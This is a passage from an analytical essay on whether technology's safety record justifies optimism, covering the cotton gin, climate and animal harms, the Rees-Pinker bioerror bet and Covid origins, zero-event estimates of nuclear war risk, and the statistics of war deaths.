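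The same distinction applies to AI. If a new system makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task as the old one but carries out a thousand times as many tasks, it makes 500 times as many in total. A developer could truthfully report that the system had become safer while the total harm grew.

The number of famines has fallen much less than the number of famine deaths. The World Peace Foundation finds about five new famines per decade before 1950 and about four since then, which suggests that societies became only slightly better at preventing famines, though much better at keeping them small. It also finds that famine deaths in the latest five years roughly equal those of the whole period from 1990 to 2000.

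### Who bore the harm

In a sum, one person's gain can also cancel another's loss. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson object to this in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who benefited from new technology over the past thousand years. They argue that the first decades of industrialisation in Britain did little for factory workers. Real wages barely rose for most of a century, while working hours got longer and disease spread in crowded cities. Broad gains came later, after workers had won more political power and new industries had created better jobs. Economic historians disagree about when wages began to rise, but even on the more optimistic estimates, many early factory workers died before the benefits arrived.

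The cotton gin is the harshest example. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine separated cotton fibre from seeds so quickly that short-staple cotton, which grew across much of the American South, became very profitable. British mills got cheap raw material and people around the world got cheap cloth. Planters forced enslaved people to move to new cotton land further south and west and to work harder there. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860.

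Output and clothing prices would make the cotton gin look like a great success. Life expectancy would not correct this impression, because it doesn't measure whether people are free. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that whether machines make life worse depends on who chooses how to use them, and that owners who can ignore the people harmed often do. Life eventually became safer for Britain's industrial workers, but a weaver in 1800 could not have relied on that.

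Averages also hide recent losses. The GBD collaborators found that between 2011 and 2023, death rates in high-income North America rose by 31.7% among people aged 25 to 29 and by 49.9% among people in their thirties. Drug overdoses, many of them from synthetic opioids, explain much of that increase. Famine has almost disappeared from most of the world, but Africa had a great famine under way in about a third of the years between 1870 and 1950 and in nearly two-thirds of the years since.

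### Harm that comes later, and harm to animals

Every record has a closing date, which favours technologies whose benefits come before their harms. Smoking usually takes decades to kill, so an account of cigarettes that closed in 1930 would have missed most of the deaths from cigarettes people had already smoked. Fossil fuels pose the same problem on a larger scale. The heat, transport and fertiliser they provided have already lengthened lives, and today's statistics include those gains, but much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries and go on warming the planet.

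The WHO has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, counting only malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. The projection leaves out war, migration and the less likely but much worse outcomes of high warming, and it stops at 2050. The harm it does count is small beside the gains from fossil fuels, and optimists can also point to the fall in disaster deaths while the world was warming as evidence that richer societies protect themselves better. But we can't yet total the harms and benefits of fossil fuels, and most of those still to come are harms.

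Whether to count animals is more a moral choice than a statistical one. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most are chickens, which are killed in roughly ten times the numbers of the early 1960s. Fast-growing breeds, antibiotics and climate-controlled sheds made this possible, and they also made meat cheap, which improved many people's diets. Someone who gives animal suffering no weight will count only the benefits to people. But if a year in a crowded shed is bad for a chicken, and matters even a hundredth as much as a bad year for a person, the numbers are so large that the harm could rival the human gains. Defenders of the track-record argument usually mean human safety when they say "life", and they should say so, because the record for animals suggests the opposite conclusion.

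### Counting harm that did not happen

So far every entry has been realised harm or a projection of it. Expected harm also includes disasters that could have happened but didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 300 million people. The expected harm is 0.005 × 300 million, or 1.5 million deaths a year. That is more than the 1.19 million people who die on the world's roads each year, although no such war has occurred.

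The result depends on the assumed figures, and estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war vary widely. At 0.05%, the expected harm would be 150,000 deaths a year, about an eighth of annual road deaths. It would equal road deaths at a probability of about 0.4%.

This entry does not reverse the verdict. Even the higher figure, 1.5 million deaths, is only about 2.5% of all deaths in a year, which is small compared with a two-thirds fall in the death rate. Expected benefits also belong in the account. If nuclear weapons deterred a third world war, the deaths that war would probably have caused count in the weapons' favour. But the example does show that a harm can be larger than one of the world's leading causes of death and still be missing from the mortality statistics.

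Pinker's doubts about putting numbers on rare disasters apply here, since nobody observed the 0.5%. But a record that leaves out the risk of nuclear war effectively gives it a probability of zero, which has even less support. Giving a range of estimates, with the assumptions stated, is more honest than omitting the risk or giving a single confident figure.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what has already happened. In 2017, Pinker bet $400 against a prediction by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had been writing about the danger of biological disasters since 2002. Rees had predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers whose winnings in this case would go to charity, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with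 the same effect as an attack. A million casualties is far below the threshold for a catastrophe as the term is used here, but far above any confirmed disaster of this kind.

They explained their reasons in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint essay for the *New Statesman*. Rees accepted the improving trends Pinker had documented but thought they encouraged too much confidence. He pointed out that one sudden loss in finance can wipe out many years of gradual gains, and he thought rare, extreme events likewise dominate the risk from biotechnology. Pinker agreed that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning huge ones are unlikely but not astronomically so. He replied that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill to engineer a superbug, and that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it".

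Pinker based that last argument on a short record. A cult in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 without killing anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and a leak from a Soviet weapons plant in 1979 killed at least 66. But his list left out the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed perhaps 700,000 people. The strain was almost identical to one that had stopped circulating in the 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, something close to the event Pinker thought unprecedented had already happened.

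Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties within six months, so the size of the disaster was never in dispute. In *World Health Statistics 2026*, the WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than expected from earlier trends, about three times the 7 million deaths that countries reported as Covid. The WHO's estimate is more than twice the number who died in great famines worldwide between 1970 and 2022. But Rees's bet excluded natural pandemics, so he could win only if the virus had come from a laboratory.

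When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts believed the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said, by the end of 2024, that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that the original terms were too vague to settle the bet and that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline.

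The rule was clear, but the outcome depended more on whether agencies would make a statement than on where the virus came from. Ridley, who had argued for a laboratory origin, went through the list of agencies in the *Spectator* in December 2024. Most had taken no position, and he didn't expect China's to accuse a Chinese laboratory. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* put the chance of two such statements at 2%. The deadline passed without them, so Pinker won under the rule.

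Yet Pinker thought Rees was more likely to have been right than wrong. He told Ridley he was still uncertain but would "go with .6 for the lab leak". Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. In his letter, Pinker acknowledged that winning the bet did not settle the scientific question.

### Where the origin of Covid stands in 2026

The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, though scientists who study the origins of viruses lean strongly towards animals. In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts convened by the WHO concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). China had not provided the early genetic sequences or the information about Wuhan's markets and laboratories that the WHO had requested. In *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, 23 of the panel's original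 members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that certainty will require more data.

Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes the main evidence for that view. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and researchers found traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory outbreak would produce such a pattern by coincidence. Supporters of the laboratory theory reply that these studies relied on incomplete Chinese data and that nobody has found an infected animal at the market. They also point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses, is in the same city.

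American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In a January 2025 memo, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one. The CIA had changed its position and had low confidence in the new one. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In June 2026 the government declassified a 2020 assessment. According to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, it argued that the institute had the capabilities for a laboratory accident but did not argue that one had happened. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that the dispute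 over unreleased records was continuing in late November.

We therefore don't know whether COVID-19, one of the largest disasters of recent decades, belongs in the record of harms from technology. We can still count it provisionally by multiplying its deaths by the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. Pinker's estimate of 0.6 gives about 13 million expected deaths. Someone who finds the market evidence convincing and puts the chance of a leak at only 5% should still count about 1.1 million, which is thousands of times the combined toll of the incidents on Pinker's original list. Counting zero would require near certainty that the virus was natural, which the WHO's panel did not claim.

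Even if COVID-19 had a natural origin, technology would still have played a part in the pandemic. Rees and Pinker both thought that air travel was making pandemics more dangerous, and they considered the development of vaccines within a year one of science's greatest achievements.

### What life expectancy includes

Optimists have a good answer to many of these objections, because life expectancy figures already include most of the costs. Deaths from smoking, dirty air, car crashes and Covid all lower the average, wherever the virus came from, and the average still rose by about 24 years between 1950 and 2023. A critic who subtracts technology's victims from that gain is counting them twice. The critic would instead have to show that other causes produced the gain, or that life would have improved even more without these technologies.

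The answer works for deaths that have already happened. It doesn't cover lost IQ points, slavery or the treatment of animals, because life expectancy doesn't measure them. Life expectancy also leaves out future harms. The 2023 figure of 76.3 years is how long a girl born that year would live, on average, if 2023 death rates applied throughout her life. It doesn't include later deaths from climate change, or the risk of a war or pandemic that could have started in 2023 but didn't.

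Even a version that allowed for such risks would barely reflect some of the worst ones. Suppose humanity faced an extra 0.1% chance of extinction every year. World life expectancy is now 73.8 years, according to the UN projections in *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic research. By a rough calculation, the added risk would shorten the average newborn's expected life by about three years, or an eighth of the gain since 1950. People would still expect to live much longer than their grandparents did, but humanity would have almost a one in ten chance of dying out over a century.

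## What years without catastrophe show about its probability

The 0.1% in that example is only an illustration, but for nuclear war we have a real record. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In August 2026, Japan was still the only country to have suffered atomic bombings, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026). Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the 1945 bombings. People who think nuclear war is unlikely often cite this record, and simple statistics can show how strongly it supports their view.

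The calculations below concern any use of a nuclear weapon in war, a much lower threshold than catastrophe. The Hiroshima bomb had killed around 140,000 people by the end of 1945, a terrible number but not a large share of humanity. A catastrophic nuclear war can't be more likely than nuclear use of any kind, so an upper limit on the probability of nuclear use also applies to catastrophic war.

### Three estimates from 81 quiet years

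Suppose that the annual probability of nuclear use, p, never changes and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without nuclear use is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, the chance of 81 such years would be 0.9⁸¹, or about 1 in 5,000, so 10% is very hard to believe.

Statisticians often reject any value of p that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 3.6% a year when n is 81. Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, 3/n, which gives 3.7% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting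 no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

The 3.6% is an upper limit, not a best guess, so quoting it as the risk is pessimistic. Multiplying several such limits together is even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

A best guess requires some opinion about p before looking at the record, which statisticians call a prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The quiet years then make high values less credible, because each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ. The weighted average is

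∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 81 years this is 1/83, or about 1.2%. Laplace's rule gives the same answer as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without, and then taking the frequency. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%. It amounts to adding only half an imaginary year of each kind, which gives 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.6%.

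Both priors are meant to represent ignorance, but one gives a best guess twice as high as the other. Both also imply a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, which few informed people in 1945 would have accepted. Laplace's rule also gives the same 1.2% probability to a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, because none has happened since 1945 either, even though such a war must be less likely than nuclear use of any size.

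*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting everything one knows into the prior instead of pretending to be ignorant. That is good advice, but the estimate then depends mostly on what people believed about nuclear war before they counted the years without one.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

The same formula shows which probabilities the record can rule out. The last column assumes that the annual probability stays the same for another century.

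| Annual probability of nuclear use | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Annual risks of 1% and 0.1% imply very different futures, but 81 years without catastrophe would be unsurprising under either. The probability of such a record is about 0.44 if the annual risk is 1% and 0.92 if it is 0.1%, so the record is about 2.1 times as likely at the lower risk. This likelihood ratio is the factor by which the record should shift the odds between the two values. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should now favour 0.1% by about two to one, while someone who began by favouring 1% by ten to one should still favour it by nearly five to one. A likelihood ratio of 20 would require about 330 years without catastrophe.

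The record is even less useful for distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because eight decades without catastrophe are only 1.08 times as likely at the lower risk. Pinker's complaint that such numbers mostly reflect how confident the assessor feels is therefore largely right for annual risks of 1% or less. It is wrong for high risks, because 10% a year does not fit the last eight decades.

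A long record of survival is also weaker evidence of future survival than people might expect. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of m more years without catastrophe after n such years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another 81 years, that is 82/163, or about 50%. Treating 1.2% as a known, fixed annual probability would give only 37%. Laplace's rule gives a higher chance because it allows for the possibility that p is much lower. The Jeffreys prior gives about 71%.

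### When the odds change from year to year

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, who has studied the risk of nuclear war for decades, writes in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) that the annual probability of such a war peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and rose again during later conflicts. He still uses a constant probability for the future because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come.

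If the probability varies from year to year, the 81 years without nuclear use are evidence about its average over the period but very little evidence about its value now. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of no nuclear use is then 0.67 × 0.995⁸⁰, or 45%, almost the same as for a steady 1% a year. The record fits both histories about equally well, but the steady 1% implies twice as much risk next year.

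The years are not fully independent either. Neighbouring years share leaders, alliances and weapons, so the risk of war may stay high or low for years at a time. If the period since 1945 contains only a few such stretches, it provides far fewer than 81 separate tests, and the next stretch could be much more dangerous than any so far. Whether war in general has become rarer is also relevant, but answering that requires evidence about many more wars.

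One could also start the count earlier, to include the bombings of 1945. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculated that one nuclear war in the 72 years up to their study would suggest a probability of about 1.4% a year. They rejected the figure because conditions were so different in the Second World War, when only one country had the bomb and nobody could deter it by threatening to retaliate. The record can also make the past look safer than it was, because people can look back only on a history they survived. This matters most for events that would leave no observers, and much less for a limited nuclear war that most people would survive.

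### Counting near misses

A near miss seems to provide more information than another quiet year. The usual way to estimate the annual probability from near misses multiplies the number of dangerous incidents per year by the chance that an incident escalates. If a serious crisis occurs once every 50 years and has a 20% chance of ending in nuclear use, the annual probability is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%.

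Counting incidents, however, adds almost nothing to the estimate. Baum and colleagues listed 60, one of which was the Second World War. The other 59, over 72 years, come to 0.82 a year. None of them led to nuclear use, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that an incident escalates at 1/61, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1.34% a year. Applying Laplace's rule directly to 72 years without nuclear use gives 1.35%. A list ten times as long would barely change the result, because each extra incident that ends harmlessly also lowers the estimated chance that an incident escalates. To improve the estimate, we have to know how close the incidents came to nuclear use.

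Hellman tried to do this in a 2008 model of a crisis like the one over Cuba, which Baum and colleagues describe. It has four steps, and the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war is the product of their values:

- Something happens that could start such a crisis: 0.06 a year, from three cases in about 50 years.
- It becomes a crisis: one in three.
- Somebody uses a nuclear weapon: between 10% and 50%.
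- The use leads to full-scale nuclear war: between 10% and 50%.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman took the numbers for the first two steps from a tiny sample of historical events. He had to guess the ranges for the last two, and those guesses account for the whole 25-fold spread.

### A model of false alarms

The most detailed calculation of this kind is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). It covers one way nuclear war could start, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack.

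When American sensors detect a possible missile launch, the officers who watch them first hold a routine conference. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the launch, they call a threat assessment conference. A sufficiently convincing alarm then goes to the president, who may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 routine conferences each year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. No American false alarm is known to have reached the president, but one reached the Russian president in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from a submarine.

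Barrett and colleagues combined these rates with the chance of passing each step, and allowed for a crisis in which a single type of sensor might be enough. They ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. In a second version, they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis. This lowered the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

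These ranges are so wide partly because the model has its own zero-event problem. No leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so to estimate the chance that one would, Barrett and colleagues started, like Laplace, by treating every value as equally likely. After a single harmless case, that method gives an average chance of one in three. They found that this was one of the inputs that matter most, and warned that the method is better for finding a range than a best estimate. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk also fell by less than they expected from the reduction alone, because fewer harmless alarms meant less evidence that alarms are harmless.

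The years without nuclear war can at least cast doubt on the highest estimates of its probability. Barrett and colleagues applied the 95% limit to the 37 years their model covered and got 8% a year, which was too high to exclude any of their main results. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, used a longer period and calculated that a constant 7% annual risk would have given a 99% chance of nuclear war between 1949 and 2019. That is a good reason to doubt the 7% figure, though it is less decisive for Barrett's model, which leaves out the weapons and warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Over the 37 years in the model, a 7% annual risk would have left about a 7% chance of no war.

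The model has other weaknesses, which its creators acknowledge. The alarm data were already three decades old in 2013, and the model assumes that Russian procedures resemble American ones. It also leaves out deliberate attacks.

### Luck or working safeguards

The main dispute about near misses is whether people were lucky or the safeguards worked. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Patricia Lewis and others argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and a 2017 study in which Bruno Tertrais argued that none has come that close since 1945.

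The Cuban missile crisis gives the best support to the view that we survived by luck. Hellman reports that President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that the Soviet Union had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, or that the submarines American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. By one account, a submarine captain ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. But other accounts say the submarine never came close to firing, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of nuclear war at only one in 100, less than a thirtieth of Kennedy's lowest figure.

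Those who credit safeguards can point to false alarms that staff caught in time. In 1960 an American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, but it had detected the rising moon. In 1980 a faulty computer chip sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Staff recognized both errors when other systems showed no missiles. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) notes that many reported false alarms ended this way, which could mean that the checks are good enough to prevent an accidental war, but it calls this very weak evidence.

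The same incident can support both pessimism and optimism. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through three of its four arming steps before it hit the ground. A pessimist can point to the three safeguards that failed, while an optimist can answer that engineers install several because they expect some to fail, and that the fourth held.

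A long list of near misses supports the optimists, because it is evidence that most of the incidents were unlikely to end in nuclear war. If ten incidents had each had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. But this argument doesn't rule out one or two much more dangerous incidents. If the missile crisis alone had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, we would still have had a two-in-three chance of avoiding it.

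Safeguards also differ in the kind of war they prevent. A second radar can expose a false alarm, but it can't stop a leader who has decided to use a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues therefore divide the possible paths to nuclear war into 14 scenarios. In six, a crisis or conventional war escalates until a state strikes first, knowing that it is not under nuclear attack. In the other eight, a state strikes because it wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these begin with a false alarm and four with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, that leaders blame on another state. The total annual rate of nuclear war is the sum of the rates for all the scenarios, but the researchers chose not to calculate it because they thought the numbers would be guesswork.

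Recent dangers mostly belong to the first six scenarios, where false-alarm checks help least. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists two of them. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale aerial combat between nuclear-armed states, with missile and drone strikes.

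A near miss can also reduce later risk if people respond by improving safeguards. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked forecasters how they would react if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. About half of the experts said they would raise their estimate of the risk of a later nuclear catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants said they would lower it, because the shock might lead governments to act.

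### What forecasters estimate

The question about accidents came from the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year over about 20 years. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

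These forecasts aren't independent of the 81 years without the use of nuclear weapons, because participants who gave low estimates cited that record as one of their reasons. They also cited deterrence and better safety mechanisms, while those who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control.

In early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a team of selected forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). They thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Rethink Priorities had earlier combined the historical frequency with surveys and forecasts to estimate a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war, including a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia. It described these figures as "deceptively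 precise", and the historical frequency is based on the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, before deterrence existed.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument to his four-step model. He says that a 10% annual risk of full-scale nuclear war is almost surely too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate is less than 1 in 500, and that 0.1% is too low. That leaves about 1%, by which he means 0.3% to 3%. The record supports only his rejection of 10%. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 60 years without such a war would be 94%. Hellman rejects 0.1% because he finds it unbelievable that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before such a war. He may be right, but he is relying on a judgement about policies and human nature rather than on the record.

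| | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | War between the US and Russia through a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | about 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | about 0.25% |
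| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | about 0.05% |

Some of these estimates differ only because people were estimating different things, since a war that kills 10 million people should be less likely than a war of any size. But Hellman's estimate for a full-scale war, which would probably kill over a billion people, is still about 20 times the superforecasters' estimate for a war that kills 10 million. Going 81 years without nuclear war is only about 2.2 times as likely under their figure as under his. Almost all of the disagreement is about why there was no war, and in particular how much deterrence and safeguards did to prevent one.

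## The decline of war as a test case

Only two cities have suffered nuclear attacks, but historians have recorded hundreds of wars, so statisticians have more data on war. Since 1945, wars between great powers and between rich countries have become extremely rare. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the long peace, and Pinker gave it a long chapter in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his history of violence. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the risk of a great war has fallen or the world has been lucky. Some call a war large if it killed a few tens of thousands of people, far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

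### Why a quiet sample misleads

War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large wars account for most of the total. Suppose that out of every 100 wars, 90 kill 10,000 people each, nine kill 100,000 each and one kills 10 million. The true average is 118,000 deaths per war, and the largest war accounts for 85% of the deaths. A historian who studies 20 wars has an 82% chance of seeing no war of the largest kind. The average in such a sample will be around 18,000, less than a sixth of the true figure. If the sample includes one war of the largest kind, the average will be more than 500,000. So the historian's estimate will almost certainly be far from the true average, and will usually be too low.

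Human height is different, because the tallest person in a crowd barely changes the average. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines an America where heights vary as much as war deaths do but the average is still 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass very short ones for a long time and learn little about the average.

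Clauset found that above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size x is roughly proportional to x^−1.53, a pattern called a power law. The share of wars larger than x then falls as x^−0.53, so wars at least ten times as large are about 30% as common. Each kills about ten times as many people, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about three times as much to the average death toll as the range below it. The average would be infinite if wars had no maximum size, but no war can kill more people than are alive.

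### Two thousand years of war

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, used that maximum to estimate the true average. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they studied 565 conflicts between AD 60 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. For most of the analysis, they scaled every death toll to the world population of 2015, as Pinker had done.

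They began by stretching the scale of deaths with the formula

z = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L)),

where y is the death toll, L is the smallest toll included and H is the world population, 7.2 billion. This moves H to infinity but leaves almost every real war where it was. They could then apply extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values of a quantity with a standard curve. After fitting the curve to the larger conflicts, they converted it back into deaths and calculated an average that allows for wars bigger than any so far.

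For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the observed average was 17.7 million deaths per conflict and the estimated true average was 36.9 million, about 2.1 times as high. With other thresholds, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is supposed to have killed 13 million people, but the real number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the fit 100,000 times, each time randomly leaving out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and the tail stayed very heavy in more than 99% of the trials.

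Those trials test the data but not the extrapolation, which assumes that wars that could kill billions of people lie on the same curve as wars that killed thousands or millions. If nuclear weapons have changed what the largest wars are like, the true average could be much higher or lower than 36.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb also found that, without scaling for population, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and those that killed at least 10 million came 133 years apart. If wars that kill at least 5 million people happen at random, once every 93 years on average, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so the absence of such a war in the 60 years before 2015 was unremarkable. Scaling the deaths in old wars to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years, which would lower that chance to 18%.

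They write that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change, which is right. But they also write that over the last 500 years humanity has been "as violent as usual", which they can't establish with a test that would probably miss a decline. Cirillo later wrote, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically", but they are at least weak evidence of a decline.

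### Pinker's reply to Taleb

The dispute began before that paper, when Taleb posted a note in 2012 called *The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion*. Pinker answered in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he had already explained heavy tails at length in his book and had repeatedly denied that great wars were impossible. He wrote that the long peace was "a fact about the past" and needed an explanation. Taleb attributed it to luck. Pinker pointed out that, if so, France and Germany were as likely to fight each other in 2012 as they had been in earlier decades and centuries.

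Pinker thought luck was an unlikely explanation because much else had changed besides the number of wars. Wars between developed states had fallen essentially to zero, and conquest had almost vanished as an aim or result of war. Governments had cut conscription, shortened military service and spent a smaller share of GDP on their armed forces. Developed states no longer made plans to fight one another. He added that scholars had noticed many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so they were not an after-the-fact explanation.

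This evidence has an advantage over a count of peaceful years, because it can get worse before a great war happens. Since Pinker wrote, Russia has invaded Ukraine to take territory, and Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription. These changes should make anyone who relied on his list less confident, while someone who only counts years since 1945 should, by that reasoning, be more confident than in 2012 because the record is longer.

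Pinker also conceded Taleb's point that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a catastrophic war. He said that war could be less likely than before while the worst possible war had become more destructive. He concluded that it is meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" and that his book never claimed it was, but the track-record argument depends on the world being safer overall.

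After the 2015 paper, Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb in the magazine *Significance*. They objected that nobody can conclude violence stayed the same after the Second World War without directly comparing the periods before and after it.

### Clauset's simulated histories

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines how surprising the long peace would be if nothing had changed. It uses data on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Its model, which the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s, is stationary, meaning that wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes always come from the same distribution.

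Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the 95 wars he studied. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 10 of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce this pattern, he kept the years in which the wars began and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes.

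About 62% of these artificial histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, meaning that at least 95% of the artificial histories would have had more large wars by then. Under the same model, any given century has a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

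The 62% is the chance of finding a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. That is the right figure if people chose to study the post-war period only because it was quiet. But they had other reasons to start in 1945, since nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from that year. If we scatter the 24 large wars at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That is still above the usual 5% cut-off, but it makes the long peace look less ordinary.

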